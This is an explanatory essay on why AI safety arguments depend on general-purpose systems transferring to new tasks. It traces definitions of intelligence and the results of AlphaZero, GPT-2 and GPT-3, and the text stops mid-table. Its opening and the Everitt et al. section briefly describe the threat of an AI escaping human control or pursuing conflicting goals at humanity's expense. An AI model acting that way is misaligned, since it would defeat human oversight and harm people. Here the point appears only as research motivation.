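# Why AI safety concern rests on general-purpose systems that transfer from training tasks to new ones

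## What the premise says, and how matters stood before 2019

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the field concerns catastrophes, such as a system escaping human control or helping a malicious user build a weapon. Many arguments for taking these outcomes seriously assume that a single system will be good at many things, including things its developers never taught it.

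The generality premise is a testable version of this assumption: AI systems increasingly do well on new tasks by transfer, meaning that training on different tasks lets them do the new one well with little or no training specific to it.

Safety arguments need the premise because transfer limits what testing can cover. If a system can do only what its developers trained it to do, they can check it on those tasks before anyone relies on it. But a system that transfers may also do other tasks, which they would have to check too, and nobody has a complete list of them.

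Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter from the early 2010s, that engineers make specialised machines safe by foreseeing what will happen inside them. A toaster's designer imagines how bread will react to the heating element but not how cloth will, so cloth in the toaster may catch fire. Engineers of nuclear reactors similarly think through which valves and computers could fail and arrange for each failure to do no great damage. A general system would act across thousands of contexts, some of which no human has yet met. Bostrom and Yudkowsky concluded that its engineers would have to verify what the system is trying to do, since they could not verify its behaviour in every setting.

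A system confined to one task can still do harm. The same chapter describes a bank that uses an algorithm to judge mortgage applications. The bank has hidden the applicants' race from the algorithm, but the algorithm still turns down black applicants, possibly because it uses their addresses. Because the algorithm does only one thing, the bank's critics know what to test. They can submit applications from ten equally qualified people and compare the answers.

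Assessors of broader systems lack this advantage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review written for governments after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, notes that the same system may give medical advice, search computer code for vulnerabilities and generate photographs. Assessors mostly rely on what the report calls "spot checks", which test behaviour in a set of specific situations. These often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world.

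### Training, tasks and transfer

A task is a kind of problem for which someone can tell good performance from bad, such as translating a sentence or winning a game of Go. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of the same review, uses most of the other basic vocabulary to explain how developers build current systems.

Most of today's AI models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple, connected processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, the model produces outputs for a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make mistakes rarer. The weights store everything the model learns in training.

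Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, which can take weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a pretrained model's weights using examples of a chosen task or behaviour. For instance, a developer might fine-tune a general model on a large collection of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and the training process adjusts it towards those that score well. The score may come from people who rate the system's answers or from the result of a game.

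The word "generalisation" covers two different achievements. The first is handling new examples of a task the system was trained on. Every useful machine learning system does this. A chess program, for example, constantly meets positions that never came up in its training, and it would be useless if it could not handle them. The second is transfer, which means using what was learned on one task to do a different one. The generality premise is about transfer. A cook who has spent a year making only omelettes generalises in the first sense by making a good omelette with new eggs and an unfamiliar pan. The same cook shows transfer by making a good custard at the first attempt, having learned from omelettes how egg sets under heat.

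The line between a new task and a variation on an old one is not sharp. A frittata, for example, can be classed as a new dish or as a thick omelette. Any claim that a system has mastered a "new task" therefore depends partly on where someone decides one task ends and the next begins. The claim is strongest when the tasks have little in common.

A cook can also become versatile by practising three hundred dishes one at a time. A diner could tell this cook from one who improvises only by ordering something that isn't on the menu. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo called the corresponding ways of building AI the task-based and the generalisation-based approach, respectively. The difference also matters to a food inspector, who can in principle certify the first cook by tasting all three hundred dishes, but doesn't know what to order from the improviser.

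### General-purpose AI is a lower bar than AGI

Bengio and colleagues define general-purpose AI as any model or system that can do many different kinds of task and is not "specialised for one specific function or domain". They contrast it with narrow AI, which is designed for one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking web search results. Lawmakers have written their own definitions since 2021.

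Artificial general intelligence (AGI) differs from general-purpose AI in that it must reach human-level performance. The glossary of the 2026 review defines AGI as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In a 2022 AXRP interview, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo set a somewhat lower bar of performance comparable to that of humans on a wide range of tasks, and admitted that this was not very precise. General-purpose AI has no minimum level of performance, so a system that is mediocre at forty unrelated tasks qualifies.

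A system can count as general-purpose even if all its tasks belong to one field. Bengio and colleagues include AlphaFold 3 and similar programs, which predict the structures of biological molecules, because people can adapt such models to related problems. A model that learned to predict protein structures can also help predict how proteins interact or where small molecules bind to them. An earlier edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), also included systems that perform a variety of tasks within one field, such as structural biology. It warned readers not to confuse general-purpose AI with AGI and called general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept".

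The weaker concept is useful for studying existing systems because they meet it. But it does not specify where a system's breadth comes from. The cook with three hundred practised dishes and the improviser are both general-purpose cooks. So the existence of general-purpose AI, which nobody disputes, does not by itself establish the generality premise.

### Breadth as the definition of intelligence

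Before 2019, theory was well ahead of the machines, and theorists had included breadth in their definitions of intelligence. The most exact definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Legg and Hutter collected definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and other experts, and concluded from what these had in common that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. They then expressed this definition as a formula.

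They use the setting of reinforcement learning, in which an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses the number of heads. With fair coins, the agent's best strategy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are heavily biased, another guess may earn more reward, and an intelligent agent will discover this after some rounds and change its strategy.

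The formula adds up how well one agent does across all such environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, a capital upsilon, is the universal intelligence of the agent, a single number.
- $\pi$ is the agent. Formally it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history.
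- $E$ is the set of environments over which the sum runs: all those whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
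- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment receives. Each extra bit of description halves it.

The limit on total reward keeps every $V$ between 0 and 1. The usual alternative is to discount later rewards, but that requires choosing a discount rate, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single measure rather than a different one for each rate.

The environments cannot all have the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the total would be infinite. Legg and Hutter chose to favour simple environments, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They argued that intelligence tests already rely on this principle. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but an examiner would mark 58 wrong. An agent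 that expects simple patterns should on average do better under the measure, so simple environments have to count for more. An environment whose shortest description is ten bits longer than another's has about a thousandth of its weight.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, has very low universal intelligence. Its $V$ is very high in chess, but chess is one term in an infinite sum, and its weight is small because it takes a fairly long program to describe. Deep Blue earns little reward in other environments. It therefore scores lower than an extremely crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation, usually repeats the best of them and sometimes acts at random. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter remarked that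 Kasparov would still be a formidable player if someone changed the rules of chess, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

Because $\pi$ is the same in every term of the sum, a developer cannot raise the score by supplying a different specialist for each environment. A single agent has to handle them all and work out from experience which one it is in.

Nobody can calculate $\Upsilon$ for a real system, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this makes the measure a definition rather than a test. They compared it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which no finite set of tests fully captures either. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter had named AIXI, is also impossible to run. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a human would score. They thought people might not score far above some learning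 algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also criticizes the choice of weights. It singles out the definition as a conscientious attempt but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind it. The weights also depend on the reference computer. Changing the computer alters $K$ by no more than a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expected to be small for any reasonable choice. However, $K$ sits in an exponent, so a shift of ten bits in one environment and none in another changes their relative weight about a thousandfold. These problems are serious for ranking two fairly capable agents, but they matter less for the comparison that concerns the generality premise, because a machine that can only play chess does badly under any weighting that does not put most of its weight on chess.

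The philosopher Nick Bostrom came to a similar view without mathematics. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses the most capable people in nearly every field, from social skills to scientific creativity. The requirement to excel in practically every field excludes chess computers. Bostrom said that large companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences either, because although they can do things that no individual can, they do worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought the subject to a wide public, kept the requirement of breadth.

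Organisations that worked on AI safety adopted the same idea. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2014), a non-profit, described an AGI as a machine that could adapt to a very wide range of situations and consistently achieve its goals in them. It said an AGI would handle arbitrary environments the way Deep Blue handles arbitrary chess positions.

### One game each

AI systems of the time were not general-purpose. Deep Blue played chess but could not play checkers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared such programs to bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn the other's skill by watching, while a human can learn both.

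In the 2010s, deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, made specialized systems far stronger, and programmers no longer had to supply the strategy. The most impressive case was DeepMind's AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how it started from random weights and learned entirely by playing against itself. After four hours of training, it overtook Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. In shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, it overtook the program Elmo in less than two hours. In Go, after eight hours, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

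One algorithm had mastered three games, but DeepMind trained a separate instance of it for each. As *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, DeepMind's engineers also designed the network's input and output layers by hand for each game, and a network that has learned shogi cannot play Go well. DeepMind could reuse the training method from game to game, but not the skill a network had learned.

The same was true of the video games that came next. OpenAI built a system for Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map, and DeepMind built one for the strategy game StarCraft II. Both games are much messier than Go because players see only part of what is happening and make thousands of decisions in a match. Each system took an enormous amount of play to train and could play only the game it was built for.

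In the AXRP interview, Ngo gave a reason to doubt that a system that is superhuman at one such game is a step towards one that is good at many. In a narrow domain, a system can get by on many memorised rules of thumb, or hold all the information it needs in its weights. Memorisation stops working when the range of situations is wide, when there is little data, or when the system has to act over long periods. The system then needs some way of getting more out of limited information. With millions of practice games, a system can succeed at Go whether or not it has this ability.

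### A safety case about machines nobody had built

In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) surveyed safety research as of May 2018. They defined AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks, and wrote that AI systems of the day solved only narrow sets of tasks. They asked why anyone should study the safety of AGI "before we even know whether it will ever exist", and gave two reasons. The first was precaution, just as a city may put up earthquake-safe buildings even if an earthquake is fairly unlikely. The second was scientific interest. They conceded that researchers could only guess at the technology, algorithms and structure of a future AGI.

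Their argument for danger relied on the Legg and Hutter measure of intelligence. An agent with more of this kind of intelligence has more control over the parts of its environment that affect its goals. If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment and one is far more intelligent, that one will typically get its way. A sufficiently intelligent AGI whose goals differ from ours would therefore achieve them at our expense. The argument requires the intelligence to be broad. A chess computer can beat every human alive but gains no control over anything beyond the board, because it is superior only at chess.

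Such arguments depended partly on their definitions. If intelligence means breadth, then predicting that machines will surpass human intelligence already includes predicting that they will be general. The record of the 2010s supported the more modest claim that developers could build a superhuman player for one well-defined game after another.

Safety researchers had no general system to point to, so they relied on the example of humans and on a trend in AI. Bostrom and Yudkowsky noted that people have walked on the Moon although none of their ancestors ever had to deal with a vacuum. This is good evidence that general intelligence is possible, but it does not show that training a neural network will produce it. Everitt and colleagues thought AI was becoming more general, since driving a car is a broader task than chess and AlphaZero had mastered several board games. The AlphaZero example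 is weak because, as noted above, each trained AlphaZero was as narrow as its predecessors.

The review also lists three surveys that asked when advanced AI would arrive. In the first, 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI gave a median date of 2045 for superhuman AGI. The second surveyed about 550 people in several groups, whose medians for human-level AGI fell between 2040 and 2050. The third asked 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015 when AI would do every task better than human workers, and their median answer was 2061. Individual answers ranged from a few years to never, which suggests that the respondents had little evidence to base them on.

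Some people in the field doubted that dangerous generality was necessary. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued that AI tools could increasingly take over AI research until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, without any part of it being an agent that plans towards a goal. He also outlined a way to keep individual systems specialised. According to Everitt and colleagues, Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen feared that systems would not stay specialised, because tools are more useful when they can take on more tasks, so competing organisations would keep widening what their tools could do. The disagreement was about what developers would choose to build, and in 2018 neither side had a general system to examine.

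## 2019: GPT-2 attempts tasks it was not trained for

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could attempt translation, summarisation and question answering without task-specific training. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues called the AI systems of the time "narrow experts" and said they wanted to move towards "competent generalists".

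Radford and colleagues suspected that systems generalised poorly because of how they were usually built. Developers collected examples of correct behaviour on one task, trained a system to imitate them, and tested it on more examples from the same collection. A system could pass this test and still behave erratically on more varied inputs. Training on many tasks at once was a possible remedy, but the two most ambitious attempts had used only 10 and 17 combinations of a dataset and a training objective. Machine learning systems typically need hundreds or thousands of examples to generalise well. If each combination counts as only one example, developers would need hundreds or thousands of datasets, and Radford and colleagues thought it would be very hard to make that many by hand.

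### From word vectors to fine-tuned networks

Language researchers had already spent years finding ways to reuse more of what a system learned. They began with word vectors, lists of numbers that an algorithm learns from ordinary text, so that words people use in similar ways get similar numbers. Researchers fed these vectors into a network designed and trained for a single task, so they reused only information about individual words. Later they also reused the internal states of networks that had processed whole sentences. These states represent a word in its context, but researchers still had to add a separate network for each task.

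The first GPT model, from 2018, made most of that extra network unnecessary. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained a transformer, a type of neural network that can relate each word in a passage directly to the words before it, on more than 7,000 unpublished books. They then fine-tuned it separately for each task, adding little more than one output layer. For example, they taught the network to judge whether one sentence follows from another by joining the two with a dollar sign and training it to label the pair. The fine-tuned models beat the previous best results on 9 of 12 datasets. When the researchers copied only some of the pretrained layers, each additional layer improved the results. Later that year, in *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues set records on eleven tasks with a network pretrained to fill gaps in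 text using the words on both sides.

This was already transfer, since learning to predict the next word of a novel helped a network answer school exam questions. It did not yet support the generality premise, which requires little or no training on the new task. Fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples of a task to achieve strong performance, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The first GPT did poorly when examples were scarce. On one dataset of 2,490 sentence pairs, it scored 56%, while an earlier system trained on several tasks together scored 61.7%.

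### How predicting text can teach a task

GPT-2 did without fine-tuning. The reason this could work at all lies in how a language model assigns a probability to a text, which it does one piece at a time:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

- $x$ is the whole text.
- $s_i$ is its $i$-th token, a word or a fragment of a word, and $n$ is the number of tokens.
- $p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$ is the probability of that token given all the tokens before it.
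- $\prod$ means that these probabilities are multiplied together.

Suppose a model gives "The" a probability of 0.05 as the first word, "cat" 0.01 after "The", and "slept" 0.02 after "The cat". The probability of "The cat slept" is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.02, or one in 100,000. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that come next in the training text.

A system that performs one task has to model $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input})$, the probability of each possible output given the input. A general system has to model $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$, because the right output for an English article depends on whether the task is to translate it into French, summarize it or answer a question about it. Some researchers had built separate components into the network for each task. In 2018 McCann and colleagues instead described the task in words. A translation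 example became a single sequence consisting of the instruction "translate to french", the English text and the French text.

In this format, the output is the last part of a text. Ordinary supervised training would score the model only on the French tokens, while language modelling scores it on every token, including the French ones. A model that predicted the whole sequence as well as possible would therefore also translate as well as possible. Radford and colleagues acknowledged that real training might not reach that optimum. In preliminary experiments with such sequences, sufficiently large models learned several tasks, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

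Web pages are rarely formatted so neatly, but they do contain demonstrations of tasks. One page in GPT-2's training data gives the French phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement", then "translated to English", then "Patented without government warranty". A model that has learned that *brevet* means "patent" will give "Patented" a higher probability than a model that has learned nothing about French. Training to predict this page therefore adjusts the weights in a direction that favours translation, even though nobody labelled it a translation exercise. Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn many tasks in this way.

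### A translation prompt, step by step

To make GPT-2 translate, the researchers gave it a prompt containing pairs of English sentences and their French translations, with an equals sign between the two sentences in each pair. Such a prompt might contain "The shop is open. = Le magasin est ouvert." and "The door is shut. = La porte est fermée.", and end with "The shop is shut. =".

GPT-2 then computes a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. Since French has followed every earlier equals sign, a good model will give "Le" a much higher probability than any English word. The software appends the most probable token to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text, which may produce "magasin", then "est", then "fermé". The researchers took the first complete sentence as the translation. The model's weights don't change during this process. In $p(\text{output} \mid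 \text{input}, \text{task})$, the example pairs specify the task, and the last English sentence is the input.

Radford and colleagues called all their tests zero-shot because they never updated the model's weights. In the usage that became standard with GPT-3, the translation test and one of the question-answering tests were few-shot, because their prompts contained examples.

The translations were poor. One French test sentence was about a man whose free hernia operation would allow him to work again. GPT-2 translated this as "the operation gratuity he had been promised would not allow him to travel".

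### The model and its scores

GPT-2 was the largest of four models that OpenAI trained for the study. It had 1.5 billion parameters, most of which are the weights described earlier. The others had 762 million, 345 million and 117 million, and the smallest was the same size as the first GPT.

The training text came from web pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to. The researchers kept only links that had earned at least three points from other users, a rough sign that someone had found the page worthwhile. This left about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text. They removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it, and overlap between the training text and the tests would have made the results harder to interpret.

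OpenAI first tested GPT-2 on the task it had trained for, predicting text, but with text from other sources. It beat the previous best result on 7 of 8 datasets, even though many of the earlier record holders had trained on text from the dataset being tested. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. On Penn Treebank, a small and widely used dataset, GPT-2 lowered the record from 46.5 to 35.8. The exception was the One Billion Word Benchmark, where it scored 42.2 against a record of 21.8. That dataset's sentences are shuffled, which removes any context longer than a sentence.

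The table compares GPT-2 with the best other systems of the time on more specific tests. The first three tests are close to text prediction, because the model only has to supply a missing word or give the right reading a higher probability than the wrong one.

| Test | Task | GPT-2 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 63.2% | 59.2% |
| Children's Book Test | Choose a missing common noun from ten words | 93.3% | 85.7% |
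| Winograd Schema Challenge | Work out what an ambiguous word refers to | 70.7% | 63.7% |
| CoQA | Answer questions about a passage | 55 F1 | nearly 89 F1 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | Summarise a news article | 21.4 ROUGE | 32.8 ROUGE |
| WMT-14 | Translate French into English | 11.5 BLEU | 33.5 BLEU, without training on translated pairs |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions | 4.1% | 30 to 50%, with a document search |

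F1, ROUGE and BLEU all measure how closely the wording of an output matches answers, summaries or translations written by people.

GPT-2 at first scored 52.7% on LAMBADA, largely because it often chose words that could continue the sentence but not end it. The researchers then filtered out very common words, such as "the", which seldom end a sentence, and accuracy rose to a record 63.2%. The prompt had not specified that the word had to be the last one, so the researchers supplied that part of the task description outside the model, through the filter.

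Among tasks that look quite different from continuing a web page, GPT-2 did best on CoQA, which tests answering questions about a passage. It matched or beat three of four baseline systems without using the more than 127,000 question-and-answer pairs those systems had trained on. But it often relied on shortcuts, such as answering any "who" question with a name from the passage. When asked whether the carriers of the 2008 Olympic torch had climbed any mountains, it answered "Everest", while most human respondents answered "yes".

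On summarisation, GPT-2 scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article (21.0). Its summaries resembled real ones but confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. Its translations from English into French scored 5 BLEU, slightly worse than replacing each word with its entry in a bilingual word list. It did better translating into English because it was much stronger in English. The researchers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had tried to remove all non-English pages from the training data. They found only about 10 megabytes of French in it, roughly a five-hundredth of the amount commonly used in earlier research on learning to translate without paired translations.

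To check whether GPT-2 had been trained on test material, Radford and colleagues also searched its training data for eight-token sequences from the tests. On average, 3.2% of the sequences in common language-modelling tests appeared there, compared with 5.9% in the tests' own official training sets. Dropping every LAMBADA passage with any overlap lowered accuracy only from 63.2% to 62.9%. About 15% of CoQA's news passages were in GPT-2's training data, but its questions and answers could not have been, because CoQA came out after the researchers stopped collecting links. Memorised test answers therefore explain little of GPT-2's performance, although the search would have missed paraphrases.

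### Records in prediction, rudimentary scores elsewhere

GPT-2's records were in text prediction and on tests closely related to it. Predicting Wikipedia after training on other web pages is mostly generalisation to new examples of the same task. The Winograd test, which its designers intended as a test of common sense, is the best candidate for a record on a new task, but it had only 273 questions and people score above 92%. Later accounts often made GPT-2 sound better than it was. Richard Ngo, who used it in 2020 as an example of the generalisation-based approach, wrote that after learning to predict the next word it achieved state-of-the-art results on many other language tasks.

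OpenAI's public announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), called the model's reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarisation "rudimentary" and its scores on such tasks "far from state-of-the-art". The research paper described GPT-2's performance without fine-tuning as far from usable in practice.

GPT-2's scores were weak, but unlike AlphaZero, it showed that a single set of weights could attempt several quite different tasks and that a user could switch between them by changing the prompt. The most direct evidence is the summarisation test, in which the researchers added "TL;DR:" after each article. People on the internet often write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a summary. Without it, the score fell from 21.4 to 15.0.

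Larger models also did better. GPT-2 answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest of the four models, which did no better than a program that always gave the most common answer for each type of question. OpenAI expected further gains from more computing power and data, and tested this the following year with GPT-3.

### Transfer or unnoticed practice

GPT-2's results did not show how much of its ability came from transfer. If the training data contains French phrases followed by their English meanings, the model has in a sense practised translation, even though nobody planned it. Later researchers tested this by removing such examples from the training data.

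Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023), in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, studied PaLM, a much larger language model from Google. They found over 30 million pairs of translated sentences in its training data, across all 44 languages they examined. When they trained small versions of PaLM without the detected pairs, the 1-billion-parameter model lost 7.4 BLEU points on translation into English from widely used languages. The 8-billion-parameter model usually lost 2 to 3 points. Larger models may need fewer translated examples, or may learn more from those the search missed.

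In a more controlled experiment, described in *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch on English plus French, German or Spanish. Removing all documents that mixed the two languages, about 2% of the total, cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Restoring only the documents that contained translations, about a seventh of those removed, raised the score to 20.2. Most of these models' translation ability therefore came from examples of translation.

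Other abilities that cross languages depended much less on such documents. Without them, scores fell from 30.4 to 27.5 on one test where the passage was in one language and the question and answer in another, and rose slightly on a similar test. Scores for reasoning and recognising paraphrases hardly changed, but this is weaker evidence because all the models did little better than guessing on some of these tests. Shao and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. Without mixed documents, the models were much worse at matching individual words across languages, but they still represented sentences with the same meaning similarly. This is better evidence of transfer than their translations, because the models had learned the correspondence between sentences almost entirely from text in one language at a time.

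The ability to follow a pattern of examples in a prompt is also puzzling, because web pages seldom contain lists of solved exercises. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, traced it to pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, which are more common. One medical text, for instance, mentions mortality rates "again in 2015" and later infant mortality "in 2013". The researchers continued pretraining GPT-2 models on text in which the last token of the second phrase in such pairs was replaced with a random one. Accuracy on simple tasks with examples in the prompt, such as changing the tense of a verb, fell by 51%, compared with 2% when the same number of tokens were replaced at random places. The experiment shows that this training can destroy the ability, but it is limited evidence of how GPT-2 first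 acquired it, because the altered text trained the models to expect broken patterns.

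## 2020: GPT-3 takes up a task from a few examples

In 2020 OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. It had nearly the same network design as GPT-2 and was also trained to predict the next token. Earlier work had found that prediction errors shrink smoothly as models grow. Brown and colleagues reasoned that the ability to pick up a task from a prompt might improve with size in the same way, because it requires a model to store many skills in its parameters. They tested this idea on dozens of tasks, including several they made up.

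### Fine-tuning and three kinds of prompt

One of the invented tasks was to restore a word after someone has moved letters from one end of it to the other. "Inevitably", for instance, becomes "lyinevitab". A short prompt for this task might look like this:

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
lyinevitab = inevitably
ndowwi = window
rdenga = garden
ketbas =
```

This is a few-shot prompt because it contains a few solved examples. A one-shot prompt would contain one example, and a zero-shot prompt would contain only the instruction and the word to unscramble. In each case GPT-3 continues the text, and the right continuation here is "basket". The examples don't change GPT-3's weights, so they don't affect its response to the next user. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning, meaning that a model gets better at a task from instructions or examples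 in its prompt alone. They left open whether the examples teach the model a task or only indicate which known task to perform, and later researchers took up that question.

Fine-tuning for the same task would require thousands of scrambled words and their solutions, and would produce a separate model specialised in unscrambling. Fine-tuned models usually scored higher in 2020, but Brown and colleagues pointed out that every task needs a new dataset, and that a large model trained on a narrow dataset can rely on accidental patterns that do not hold elsewhere. They did not fine-tune GPT-3 for any of their tests.

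The few-shot prompts usually had between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. The researchers drew the examples at random from each task's training set. If a task had a separate set of practice questions with known answers, they used it to test several numbers of examples and kept the best. The few-shot scores on those tasks therefore benefited from somewhat more labelled data than the prompts contained.

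### Larger models gain more from examples

OpenAI trained eight models for the study, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens, so differences in their performance mostly reflect their size. About 60% of the training text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The rest came from an enlarged version of GPT-2's training data, two sets of books and the English Wikipedia.

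Brown and colleagues averaged the results of 42 benchmarks that measure accuracy. Zero-shot scores rose steadily with model size, and few-shot scores rose faster. The researchers warned that this average was not a rigorous measure, but individual tests showed the same pattern. GPT-2 had needed a filter for LAMBADA, the last-word test. The researchers instead showed GPT-3 example passages that each ended in a blank, followed by the missing word. With several of these examples, its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, compared with a previous record of 68.0%. The same format lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7% to 22.0%.

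Examples also helped GPT-3 write news articles. When a prompt held only the first sentence of a news story, GPT-3 often wrote replies to it, as if it were a tweet. When the researchers put three earlier articles in the prompt, followed by the title and subtitle of a new one, GPT-3 reliably wrote articles. About 80 people tried to tell these from real ones and were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

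The table shows results on five tests that existed before GPT-3. CoQA and QuAC scores are F1, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA: questions about a passage | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| TriviaQA: quiz questions | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions: factual questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |
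| QuAC: a student questioning a teacher | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| RACE: high school English exams | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |

GPT-2 had scored 55 on CoQA and 4.1% on Natural Questions. GPT-3's TriviaQA result is the most impressive, because GPT-3 had to answer from its weights, while the fine-tuned system that scored 68.0% could search 21 million documents. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per task to overtake a version of BERT that had trained on 125,000 examples.

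GPT-3 did badly on RACE and QuAC, and worse on ANLI. ANLI asks whether a second statement follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither, and it consists of items collected because language models get them wrong. Guessing gives about 33%. The seven smaller models scored around that level, and GPT-3 scored between 34% and 40% on the test's three rounds. On Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, no better than guessing.

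Brown and colleagues noticed that many of these weaknesses were in tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. They suspected that the network's design was the cause, because GPT-3 processes text in one direction only, whereas BERT uses the words on both sides of each word. If they were right, making GPT-3 larger might never have fixed the problem.

### Tasks that the training text probably lacked

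As with GPT-2's translations, GPT-3's high scores on established tests may partly reflect unnoticed examples in its training data, because the web contains many quiz questions with answers. The invented tasks are better evidence that GPT-3 can learn a task from a few examples, because people rarely write things like "lyinevitab = inevitably".

Each of the five word tasks used 10,000 common words, and each few-shot prompt contained 100 examples. The table gives GPT-3's accuracy in per cent.

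| Task | Example | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycled letters | lyinevitab = inevitably | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagram, first and last letter fixed | criroptuon = corruption | 2.3 | 8.6 | 15.1 |
| Anagram, two letters fixed at each end | opoepnnt = opponent | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |
| Inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Reversed word | stcejbo = objects | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

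The rise from 3.7% to 37.9% on cycled letters suggests that GPT-3 got something from the examples that it could not get from the instruction. Part of this was information about the task, since the instruction to "unscramble the letters" was the same for all five tasks and did not specify how the letters had moved. But GPT-3 also had to carry out the operation. This is harder for a language model than it looks, because GPT-3 receives tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, and must have learned how they are spelled before it can rearrange their letters.

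GPT-3 could not pick up every rule that a prompt demonstrated. Giving it 100 examples made almost no difference to its performance on reversed words, even though reversal is the simplest of the five rules to state and, unlike an anagram, requires no search.

Brown and colleagues also gave GPT-3 definitions of made-up words and asked it to use each one in a sentence. When "screeg" was defined as swinging a sword at something, GPT-3 formed a plausible past tense in a sentence about people who "screeghed at each other for several minutes" and then ate ice cream. The test had only a handful of words, but the researchers did not discard any attempts.

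### Arithmetic and the search for memorised sums

The arithmetic tests consisted of questions in plain English, such as "What is 48 plus 76?", with 2,000 random problems of each type. An answer counted only if every digit was correct. GPT-3's few-shot accuracy fell quickly as the numbers grew longer:

| Digits in each number | Addition | Subtraction |
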